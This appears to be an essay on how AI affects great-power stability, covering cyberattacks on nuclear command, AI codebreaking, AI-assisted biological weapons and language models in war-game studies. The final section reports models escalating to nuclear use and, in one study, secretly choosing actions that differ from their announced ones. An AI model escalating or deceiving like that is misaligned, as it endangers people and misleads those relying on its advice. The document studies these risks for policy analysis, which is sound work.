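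Defenders can use the same models. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in a single release of Firefox in April. In the final of a 2025 DARPA contest, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. In August 2026 more than 100 companies said in an open letter that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. But Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that they also said organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks.

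Krishnan doubts that defenders can keep up. When he wrote in April, software makers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos had found. He argues that defenders have to fix every flaw because an attacker needs only one, and each repair has to pass through testing, certification and procurement. Operators can't halt a nuclear reactor every time its software needs an update. He also cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos within 6 to 18 months. Epoch AI later found that open models trail closed ones by 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity, which fits the short end of that range.

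Krishnan's asymmetry is a good reason to worry about hospitals and water companies, but it works the other way for a nuclear arsenal. An attacker needs only one way in to shut down a hospital, but to prevent nuclear retaliation they have to block every route a launch order could take, all at the same time. Lindsay also thinks defenders are in a better position when the target is complex and valuable, because they can watch it closely.

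### Breaking into nuclear command

States were trying to disrupt one another's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) long before AI. Lindsay describes Canopy Wing, an American Cold War programme to degrade Soviet control of nuclear and conventional forces. Warsaw Pact officials who learned of it through espionage said it "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines."

Lindsay lists 21 ways cyber operations could lead to nuclear escalation. Most involve confusion or error, but the one he considers most dangerous could happen even if both sides are thinking clearly. In Fearon's example of two states dividing $100, war is worth $30 to each. If one state secretly breaks into the other's command system and raises its chance of winning from 50% to 95%, war becomes worth $75 to it. The other state doesn't know about the breach and still insists on at least $30, so no split satisfies both.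 The first state cannot justify its demand without revealing the breach.

A nuclear war would be so destructive that both sides would normally prefer many possible deals to fighting. But a state that thinks it can block its rival's launch orders may also think it would escape most of the damage, and it could easily be wrong. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, writes that the games show overconfidence is especially dangerous when a cyber weapon threatens the other side's second-strike forces.

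Lindsay still considers all of these paths to nuclear war very unlikely. Hackers would need to carry out long reconnaissance, rehearse the attack, and predict how enemy officers would improvise once their systems failed. Stuxnet took years to prepare, and its target was an enrichment plant, not a working nuclear force. AI can speed up the search for flaws, but attackers would still have no full copy of Russia's command system and its staff to practise on. Fearon's objection that no one can test a disarming strike therefore applies here too. Lindsay thinks the danger is greatest when a strong hacking power faces a country with a small arsenal and weak cyber defences, as when the United States faces North Korea. He rates the risk among the United States, Russia and China as moderate.

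#### How a network's layout affects the danger

A single break-in can do much more damage to some networks than to others. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) compares networks that depend on a few large hubs with those that have many small nodes and overlapping routes. Hubs make a network efficient and easy to control, but losing one can bring down much of the system. A network of many small nodes survives losses better but costs more. Schneider also considers whether nuclear forces share their network with conventional ones. Each combination of network structure and sharing has its own main danger.

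| | A few large hubs | Many small nodes |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared with conventional forces** | Inadvertent escalation | Accidental nuclear use |
| **Separate nuclear network** | Deliberate first use | Most resilient, but least efficient and most expensive |

A separate nuclear network with a few hubs gives an attacker a clear target and the strongest temptation to strike first. If the hubs also serve conventional forces, an enemy fighting a conventional war might attack them without meaning to threaten nuclear forces, and the victim might think a nuclear strike was coming. One attack on a large shared network is unlikely to do much harm, but the network is so complicated that the attack could have unexpected effects.

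American early warning once relied on a handful of satellites. Today many more sensors send data to a few processing centres, where software sorts it, increasingly with AI. So losing a sensor matters less than it used to, but losing a processing centre matters more. Command posts are few by design, because political leaders want tight control over nuclear weapons. Schneider considers them the hardest and most dangerous targets to hack.

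She worries most about false data. Hackers are more likely to succeed in corrupting some of a centre's information than in shutting the centre down, and operators who discover the corruption may stop trusting everything else on their screens. If their forces are already on high alert, a small error could then lead to an accidental launch. The record so far is somewhat reassuring, because people have been very cautious about acting on nuclear alarms that might be false.

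#### Why isolation is only a partial defence

Disconnecting nuclear systems from outside networks makes a remote attack much harder, but Stuxnet got into the Natanz plant even though the plant was disconnected from the internet. An isolated system still has suppliers, maintenance staff and people who carry data in and out. Schneider considers buried cables on home territory the most secure links, but submarines at sea and bombers in flight have to use radio.

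NC3 also depends on less secure systems, such as the electricity supply. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021), a joint study by American and Chinese experts, adds that decades of piecemeal upgrades have left a mix of old and new equipment that hardly anyone fully understands. Isolation can also slow repairs. If AI finds a flaw overnight but technicians need a year to visit every site, the defender gains little from the speed. Manual backups may help more, because they let commanders pass orders even after a hack succeeds.

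#### When spying looks like an attack

States have peaceful reasons to spy on a rival's NC3, such as checking that the rival is not preparing to launch, but spying and sabotage require much the same access. Lindsay points out that even Stuxnet began as reconnaissance. A government that finds an intruder in its warning system during a crisis cannot tell whether the intruder is watching for an attack or preparing one. This is the most dangerous of Jervis's four worlds, in which attack seems to have the advantage and cannot be distinguished from defence.

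Better AI defences could make this worse for a while. A defender that scanned its networks with a new model might uncover several years-old intrusions. If a crisis prompted the scan, the defender could easily mistake old espionage for a new plan of attack.

### The codebreaking alarm of late 2026

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. With a shared-key cipher such as AES, both sides already hold the same secret key. Public-key methods such as RSA let people who have never met communicate securely, and they depend on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve. A large quantum computer could solve the one behind RSA, so governments and companies are moving to "post-quantum" methods, many of which use lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

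AI began to produce new results in codebreaking in the summer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers found with Mythos Preview. One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for signing messages. The other was a faster attack on a version of AES with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten. The HAWK research took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Neither result affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought this was the best time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because it could expose weak designs while the world was still choosing new ones, unless it could break all the new designs too.

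On 30 November Anthropic published a more general result. Its model had found a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time. In simplified form, the work for a problem of size *n* grows like *n* raised to the power log₂ *n*, so doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises the work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2⁸¹. If the work grew exponentially, like 2ⁿ, the same doubling would raise it from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². Enlarging these lattices therefore adds much less protection against a quantum computer than cryptographers had believed.

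The simplified formula leaves out factors that make the attack infeasible today. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. For comparison, the observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The standards also keep *n* fixed at 256 and add security in another way. The panel expects the attack to improve, but still advises organisations to keep moving to post-quantum encryption, because a quantum computer could break the older methods far more easily. It also recommends combining methods that rely on different mathematics.

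The US government worried more about other discoveries, which the companies have not published. On 2 December three agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, said AI companies had told them of weaknesses in "some cryptographic systems currently in use." The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The NSA did not say which systems were affected (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

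The next day The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the agency wanted to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with it. In a joint statement on 5 December that did not mention a pause, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said they had reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to the findings, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

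The companies said these weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards and have nothing to do with Anthropic's lattice papers. This suggests that the weaknesses concern older public-key methods such as RSA, though the companies have not said so. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that intelligence officials fear China could steal the work. By 8 December the NSA was disputing reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Outsiders have little information because those who know the details are sworn to secrecy, as Soghoian (2026) understands it in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*.

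### Power without a visible trigger

Codebreaking can give one state an advantage without its rival noticing. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, Japan asked for a battle fleet 70% as large as America's. American codebreakers read a message from Tokyo showing that Japan would accept 60% if necessary, so the American negotiators held out for 60% and got it. Japan found out in 1931, when the former head of the American codebreaking office published a book about it. In Fearon's example of two states dividing $100, a state that knows its rival would settle for just over $30 can keep nearly $70, and the rival sees only a tough negotiator.

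A rival can see a new missile field and may attack before it is finished, but it would probably never see a mathematical discovery on a company's servers. Codebreaking could make war less likely, because a state that knows what its rival will accept is less likely to demand too much. Codebreaking is more dangerous if the decoded messages reveal where submarines or mobile launchers are, or if the codebreaker can forge orders. Armed forces can reduce that danger by distributing shared keys in advance, so that their most important messages do not depend on public-key methods.

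New encryption protects only messages sent after it is adopted. According to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. They can store what they cannot read and wait for a better way to decrypt it. If someone breaks a cipher in 2032, a 2026 order to move a ship will be useless, but a description of how much noise a submarine makes could be valuable for as long as the submarine is in service.

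In the 1940s, American codebreakers began to decipher Soviet cables that they had collected during the Second World War. The Soviet Union could not protect those cables by adopting stronger codes, because the Americans already had copies. In 1949, the deciphered cables helped to identify Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed atomic bomb secrets to Moscow.

### First use, sabotage or restraint?

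A state with hidden access to a rival's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems may feel pressure to use it early. Lindsay points out that networks change once a war starts, as equipment breaks and the enemy switches to wartime procedures, so the access may soon stop working. If the victim discovers the intrusion, it may also feel pressure to act early, because it may fear losing the ability to give orders.

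A state that can read a rival's secret messages has reason to be patient, because acting on them too openly can reveal that it has read them. A state that fears codebreaking can change its encryption, as the United States is now trying to do, which is much safer than attacking. The December warning gave China and Russia the same advice, which reduced any advantage Washington might have had. Officials may have expected a rival to find or steal the same methods before long. A rival that is behind would also gain more from theft than from sabotage, because it could then read messages too.

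States could promise to stay out of each other's core NC3. Perkovich and colleagues considered having each side share a list of its core systems, but hackers could also use the list to find targets. In another version, a state that detected an intruder would notify the other side and expect it to withdraw. The Chinese participants generally welcomed such pledges, while the American experts mostly considered them inadvisable or impractical. Neither side could verify that the other was complying, since a successful intrusion goes undetected. The study also suggests requiring senior leaders to approve any operation against NC3, a rule that a government could adopt on its own.

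Schneider notes that studies of real cyber operations, war games and surveys have found little sign that hacking makes crises more violent. But most of that evidence concerns operations with limited effects, and very little of it concerns AI agents that could run many operations at once.

Tests against active defenders would show much more about the danger to NC3 than the tests published so far. How quickly armed forces can patch isolated systems also matters, because AI helps the attacker most if it can replace lost access faster than defenders can remove it. For codebreaking, the dates to watch are when states finish changing their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish in the first half of 2027, but the US government was aiming for 2035 before the December warning. A rival that secretly broke the old methods in 2028 could have years to read whatever still depended on them.

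## Do AI-designed biological weapons shift the balance between great powers?

Great powers have found little use for biological weapons, mainly because a government has much less control over a disease than over codebreaking, where it can choose which messages to read and when to act on them. AI could give an attacker somewhat more control, and it could also put these weapons within reach of people who have little to fear from nuclear retaliation.

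### Why great powers have had little use for them

Biological weapons act too slowly to disarm a nuclear rival. The rival needs well under an hour to launch its missiles, while most infections take days to make anyone ill. An epidemic would also leave the missiles undamaged, and the crew of a submarine on patrol may go two months or more without meeting anyone else.

A contagious disease can spread back to the attacker. Japan, the only country to use biological weapons on a large scale in modern times, spread disease in China during the Second World War. One campaign in 1942 reportedly killed about 1,700 Japanese soldiers.

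The results are also hard to predict, because they depend on how people behave once they hear of an outbreak and how quickly doctors respond. A government cannot test how an epidemic would unfold without starting one. *Trump-Xi Summit*, a September 2026 essay from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, describes biological weapons as potentially cheap and devastating but slow and unpredictable compared with other weapons.

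A great power can punish a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy allows a nuclear response to an attack with any weapon of mass destruction, and the United States has never ruled out a nuclear response to such an attack by another nuclear power. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, but a state that had killed millions of Chinese people could hardly count on China to keep that promise.

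Suppose an attacker hopes to gain *G*, would lose *L* if the victim retaliated, and puts the chance of retaliation at *q*. The attack looks worthwhile only if *q* is below *G/L*. If *L* is 50 times *G*, a 2% chance of nuclear retaliation is enough to deter the attack.

In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon writes that states are restrained by deterrence, arms control and the difficulty of keeping their own populations healthy. He adds that scholars have not agreed on why armies have used biological weapons so rarely.

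### What AI could change

AI might make a biological weapon's effects more predictable by helping designers choose how the disease behaves. The most alarming possibility is a pathogen that harms one population and spares another. Fearon considers this a risk, but thinks human genetic variation and the complexity of immune systems would make such a pathogen hard to design. He also cites a 2025 review by Nicole Wheeler, who found experts divided over whether anyone could design an effective pandemic pathogen at all.

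Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, argues that AI makes sophisticated weapons easier to design but doesn't remove the difficulty of using them or the reasons not to. This is persuasive for diseases that spread among people, but less so for attacks on farming or equipment, which Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, includes among the threats governments now need to cover. Such an attack might not infect anyone, and the victim might not consider it serious enough for a nuclear response. But it would weaken the victim's economy slowly and leave its nuclear forces intact.

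An attacker could try to protect its own people by developing a vaccine alongside the weapon. If each infected person would otherwise pass the disease to three others, about two-thirds of the population must be immune to stop it spreading. In China that would be more than 900 million people. China took about nine months to vaccinate a billion people against COVID-19, and other countries could see the campaign happening. A government could claim the vaccine was for something else, but a foreign intelligence service that obtained a dose could analyse it. Vaccinating only leaders and soldiers would be easier to hide, but the disease might wreck the economy that supports them.

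The victim would still be at a serious disadvantage if the attacker had a vaccine ready. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December, after large trials. AI that speeds up only vaccine design can do little to shorten such a delay.

Making attacks harder to attribute would weaken deterrence more directly. In the example above, an attacker would no longer be deterred if it could cut the chance of retaliation from 20% to 1% by passing off its attack as a natural outbreak. AI might help disguise the attack, but it might also help investigators trace where the pathogen came from. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats both attribution and the ability to withstand an outbreak as ways to deter an attack.

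A government might also blame a rival for an outbreak that was natural or accidental. In March 2020 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested the US Army might have brought COVID-19 to Wuhan, while many American officials suspect it escaped from a Chinese laboratory. Neither accusation led to a military crisis, but a similar outbreak during a confrontation over Taiwan would be much more dangerous.

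Governments already know little about each other's programmes. The US State Department believes Russia still has an offensive biological weapons programme and says it cannot tell whether China has ended an earlier one. Both countries deny having such weapons. NTI suggests American efforts to stay ahead in AI and deny China access to it could also make Beijing more distrustful of American intentions in biology. China might then expand its biodefence research, which would look suspicious to Washington.

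### What tests of AI models have found

The best evidence concerns whether chatbots help people without specialist training make biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic added stricter safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help them do so. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the agent would meaningfully help a novice.

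AI seems to help more with planning than with laboratory work. In a small Anthropic trial, people with Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high on written plans for acquiring a biological weapon as people with only the internet. Active Site, a research organisation, then ran a larger laboratory trial in summer 2025, giving 153 novices eight weeks to complete tasks relevant to working with viruses. About 5% of those with AI finished the core tasks, compared with 7% of those with only the internet. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

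These trials used models from mid-2025, and current models are far more capable. Experts might also benefit in different ways than novices do. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that models could already outperform PhD-level biologists at working out why an experiment had gone wrong.

AI tools built specifically for biology have also advanced. In March 2025 the US National Academies judged that such tools could not yet design a new virus. By August 2026 American researchers had used AI to design viruses that infect only bacteria. That is a long way from designing a disease that would spread among people, but it made part of the assessment out of date in under 18 months.

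According to NTI, Anthropic's September 2026 threat report was the company's first to document misuse that could support the development of biological weapons, and Google reported one user who tried to create a guide to making them. Intent was hard to judge because a vaccine researcher might ask the same questions. Anthropic looked at clues such as whether users hid their identity and whether their institutions were credible. In one case, its safeguards let Claude answer because the stated aim of the research was to make a pathogen less harmful.

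None of these assessments measured the chance of a successful attack. A responsible laboratory cannot have volunteers make and release a weapon, so it tests separate steps and has to guess how they combine. Most tests also omit how much AI would help a government that already has trained scientists, money and secret laboratories, which is what matters for the military balance. Such a government needs a chatbot's basic advice less but could make better use of an advanced design tool.

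### Why wider access may be the greater danger

Fearon is more worried about individuals, small groups and laboratory accidents than about states. He thinks AGI is unlikely to end great powers' vulnerability to nuclear attack, but could give many more people the means to kill on a large scale. If anyone could make a deadly and highly infectious pathogen, he writes, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try.

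The chance of a biological attack depends heavily on how many states and groups are able to carry one out. If each one able to start a mass-casualty outbreak has a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 1% a year with ten of them and 63% with 1,000. Small groups may also be harder to deter than states, since a cult has no cities to lose and its members may be willing to die.

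Biological attacks have been hard to carry out. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with trained scientists, attempted several in the early 1990s without killing anyone. In 1995 it killed 13 people with a chemical weapon on the Tokyo subway. Fearon notes that making and delivering an agent on an industrial scale brings new difficulties and more chances of detection. A pathogen that spread by itself would avoid much of that work, so he thinks AGI could be dangerous if it made such pathogens easy to design.

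Fearon's ranking looks right on present evidence. Even a very effective biological weapon would leave a rival's missiles in place, while modestly improving small groups' capabilities would add attackers whom those missiles do not deter. The two dangers overlap when a state secretly helps a terrorist group, partly in the hope of avoiding blame.

### Where the common interest ends

The United States and China would both suffer from a pandemic started by a third party. Making it harder for terrorists to get a biological weapon would not weaken either country's ability to deter the other. Fearon compares this to nuclear proliferation, which Washington and Moscow worked together to limit even while expanding their own arsenals. American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue have discussed their shared concern about AI-enabled biological risks, according to Brookings' *From Geneva*.

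The same knowledge is valuable for medicine and industry. Thousands of companies need genetic sequencing, DNA synthesis and software for designing proteins, whereas few need highly enriched uranium. Fearon expects cooperation to be much harder than it was for nuclear weapons, because open science has large benefits and forbidden work is difficult to spot. Controls that keep a tool from terrorists could also keep it from Chinese drug companies, and Beijing may suspect that this is their real purpose. Lewis, conversely, suspects that China might enter talks to slow American developers.

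Rivalry can hinder cooperation even on measures that give neither side a military advantage. In 2021 Chinese and American academics helped write the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for scientists. At talks in Geneva in August 2026, the United States proposed deleting a sentence that mentioned the guidelines, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). China had already agreed to replace "endorse" with "acknowledge" and refused to go further.

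### A ban without inspectors

Those talks concern the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. President Nixon had ended the American programme in November 1969 without waiting for a treaty. His officials doubted that the weapons had much military value, and he could already deter their use with nuclear weapons. His speechwriter William Safire remembered him saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." The United States also had an interest in discouraging a cheap weapon that could give poorer countries some of the destructive power of a nuclear state.

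The Soviet Union at first wanted a single treaty on chemical and biological weapons, but agreed in 1971 to deal with biological weapons separately. The resulting treaty imposed little on the Soviet Union because it did not provide for inspections. A government that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, as Russia does now.

After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its weapons programme in secret. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom believed that the United States was cheating too. In 1979 an accidental release from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had only a vague idea of the programme's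 size until a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The ban on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it for nearly two decades. It gained no visible advantage over the United States, whose nuclear forces were as dangerous as before. This fits Jervis's view that states cooperate more easily when they lose little if others cheat. If AI made biological weapons easier to control, cheating would become more valuable, and governments would have more reason to insist on inspections.

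Negotiators spent the second half of the 1990s drafting a protocol that would have added inspections. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would catch few cheats and put commercial and biodefence secrets at risk. That September, The New York Times revealed that American agencies had been running secret biodefence projects, including one to see whether terrorists could build a weapons plant without anyone noticing. The US government considered this work defensive and legal, but an inspector who found a similar plant in Russia would probably have suspected an offensive weapons programme.

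Part of the difficulty is that the Convention bans activities according to their purpose. This lets it cover pathogens that no one has yet discovered or designed, as CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains. But inspectors then have to judge why a laboratory has something as well as what it has.

### The American proposal for AI verification

In a speech to the United Nations on 23 September 2025, President Trump announced an international effort to enforce the Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust." The announcement was a surprise after more than two decades of American reluctance. The speech also blamed "reckless experiments overseas" for the COVID-19 pandemic, which was unlikely to gain China's support. The next day, White House official Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" attempts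 by international bodies to govern AI, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*.

Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged governments to use the political opening and worry less about the details. But The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* reported that Washington published no plan and submitted no working paper to the December 2025 talks. At a lunchtime event there, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested using AI to help governments fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research and screen DNA orders. He said AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but his closing call for new thinking on verification did not mention AI. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) took DiNanno's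 presence as a sign of political attention, but also found much unresolved. Russian objections reduced the official meeting to one day of procedure.

AI could make existing information more useful by comparing a country's declarations with its scientific papers and trade records. But Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that AI cannot create a verification regime that governments have not agreed to. Software would not get an inspector into a closed laboratory, and Soviet officials would have been very unlikely to declare Biopreparat's weapons work. Russia and China would also want to know who had trained the system before they accepted accusations based on its output.

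By February 2026 governments had agreed that the Convention's 2027 review conference should set up a new group on compliance and verification. They disagreed about what the group should cover, and in August the United States questioned a reference to "legally-binding" measures. CBW Events' daily reports on the August session do not mention the American AI proposal. Negotiators had provisionally agreed 93.5% of the wider text by then, though NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes export controls as still deeply contested.

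On 7 December, delegates began the last five days of talks before the conference. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told them in a video message that AI was making it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons. The talks work by consensus, so any government taking part could block the text. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 review conference, had warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding."

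## Does AI advice or automation make a crisis more likely to escalate?

A leader who hears that missiles are on the way has only minutes to respond. AI could affect that response by searching satellite images and other data for signs of an attack, recommending what to do, or acting on authority that a commander gave it in advance.

| Use of AI | Time to decide | Typical error | Ability to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
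| Warning and intelligence | More, if it spots preparations early | A false alarm or a missed attack | High, because people still choose the response |
| Advice to commanders | More if it saves staff work, less if it speeds up both sides | A plausible plan that rests on a wrong assumption | High in principle, lower if leaders stop questioning the advice |
| Delegated action | Little or none once the system is on | The planned response to something that has not happened | Low, unless someone can cancel the order in time |

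All nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said that people will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Modern War Institute essay cites Herbert Lin of Stanford University, who points out that these promises are vague. They often don't make clear whether keeping a "human in the loop" also applies to assessing early-warning data or recommending targets. A president could make the final decision and still depend on software for nearly all his information about the attack.

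### Better warning and false alarms

AI could make a crisis safer by catching mistakes. In the Soviet false alarm of 1983, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the warning partly because it showed only five missiles and he expected a real attack to involve hundreds. Software could make that check in seconds and compare the warning with data from other sensors. But Rendall and colleagues warn that AI short of superintelligence might overlook things that people grasp intuitively.

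AI could reduce false alarms without reducing mistaken attacks. Suppose that on any day of a crisis there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a rival is preparing to strike. A warning system detects 99% of real preparations, but also raises the alarm on 1% of other days. After an alarm, the chance that the rival is preparing to strike is only about 9%, because false alarms are much more common than real preparations. If AI cuts false alarms to 0.1% of those other days, that chance rises to about 50%. Leaders may then be more willing to attack in response to an alarm, even though about half of alarms would still be false.

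A leader with secure nuclear forces might wait unless an attack looked 90% likely, and so would wait after an alarm from either the old warning system or the new one. A leader who could avoid most of the damage by striking first might act at 20%. That leader would ignore the old system's alarms but act on the new one's, even though half of those would still be false. Better warning is therefore safest when both sides can already survive a first strike.

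Good software also can't make up for bad information. In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, collected possible signs of a Western nuclear attack in an operation called RYaN, which used a computer model to assess the balance of power. Moscow told its officers abroad to report alarming signs even if they did not believe them, and then became alarmed by their reports.

A modern rival could corrupt the information on purpose. The Modern War Institute essay describes how AI might insert fake images into a satellite feed or imitate someone in the nuclear chain of command. An attacker would normally use such tricks to hide its missiles, but a third country that wanted two others to fight might use them to show missiles that aren't there.

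### How models behave in simulated crises

Researchers have mostly studied AI advice by having language models play the leaders in a war game. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had a model control eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. They tested five models in three opening situations, with ten runs of each combination. For each country, the model could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack.

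All five models escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated later, even when the game opened without a conflict. Nuclear attacks were rare among models with the usual safety training. GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none, and nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions. For a version of GPT-4 without that training, the figure was about 7%. That version once justified an attack with "We have it! Let's use it."

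In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 107 national security experts in 21 teams. The players advised an American president during a fictional clash between a US carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for 8.

In the first of the game's two moves, the models were more likely than the experts to escalate. GPT-3.5, for example, was more likely to let a new AI weapon fire automatically. The second move showed no clear pattern. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, so the models would be a poor guide to how a particular leader might behave. An expanded version of *Human vs. Machine* (2024), with 214 experts, reached the same broad conclusions.

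In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) lead two fictional nuclear powers through 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intended action and secretly chose their actual one, which could be different. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Random accidents sometimes made an action more extreme than the model had chosen, and only the side that took the action knew it was an accident.

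At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases accidents escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. It lost all four open-ended games against other models and won six of eight with a deadline. The deadline games also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change. Still, a model that seems cautious in an open-ended test might give much more aggressive advice in a real crisis when an ultimatum is about to expire.

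The rules of Payne's game also gave a model trying to win good reason to escalate and little reason to make concessions. On each turn, the side that escalated more gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Mutual destruction occurred only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn.

Models choose nuclear attack much less often when they answer one question at a time. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues put 151 scenarios to eight American and Chinese models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. They chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model.

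Part of the gap between the two studies comes from counting games instead of decisions. Payne's games had about 31 decisions each. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it at least once. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules and from the way each model reacted to the other's moves.

The models' advice is also inconsistent, which is a more practical problem for a government. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and the models gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officials could ask the same model about the same crisis and get very different recommendations.

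The language of a prompt can affect whether a model chooses a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave models a single decision about whether to destroy an opponent that could not retaliate. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. Touchent told the models to win and did not mention any harm to people, so the launch rates are weak evidence of how models would behave in a real crisis. The difference between languages is more worrying, because a government that tests a model only in English may not know how it behaves in Russian or Chinese.

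### From simulated leaders to real ones

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models provide evidence about models, not about the people who would make the decisions. They also suggest that models escalate because of the text they are trained on. Strategists have written far more about making threats than about backing down, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Training data includes those public statements but rarely the private discussions in which officials express doubts. This explanation is plausible, but no one has tested it by changing a model's training data.

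An article in War on the Rocks notes that games with human players strongly encourage the players to act, which real crises do not. A real leader can often wait for more information or do nothing.

None of these experiments tested how a leader responds to an AI adviser. Researchers could give experienced officials the same crisis scenario with and without an AI adviser and compare their decisions. The evidence so far shows that models can give aggressive and inconsistent advice, but not how often officials would follow it.

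AI advice might also calm a crisis. Rendall and colleagues note that AI might be less prone to the emotions and mental limits that lead people to misread each other. Panda and Reddie propose using models to help human players think through an opponent's likely responses. A tired president might benefit from an AI adviser that could explain how Beijing would interpret an order to disperse missiles.

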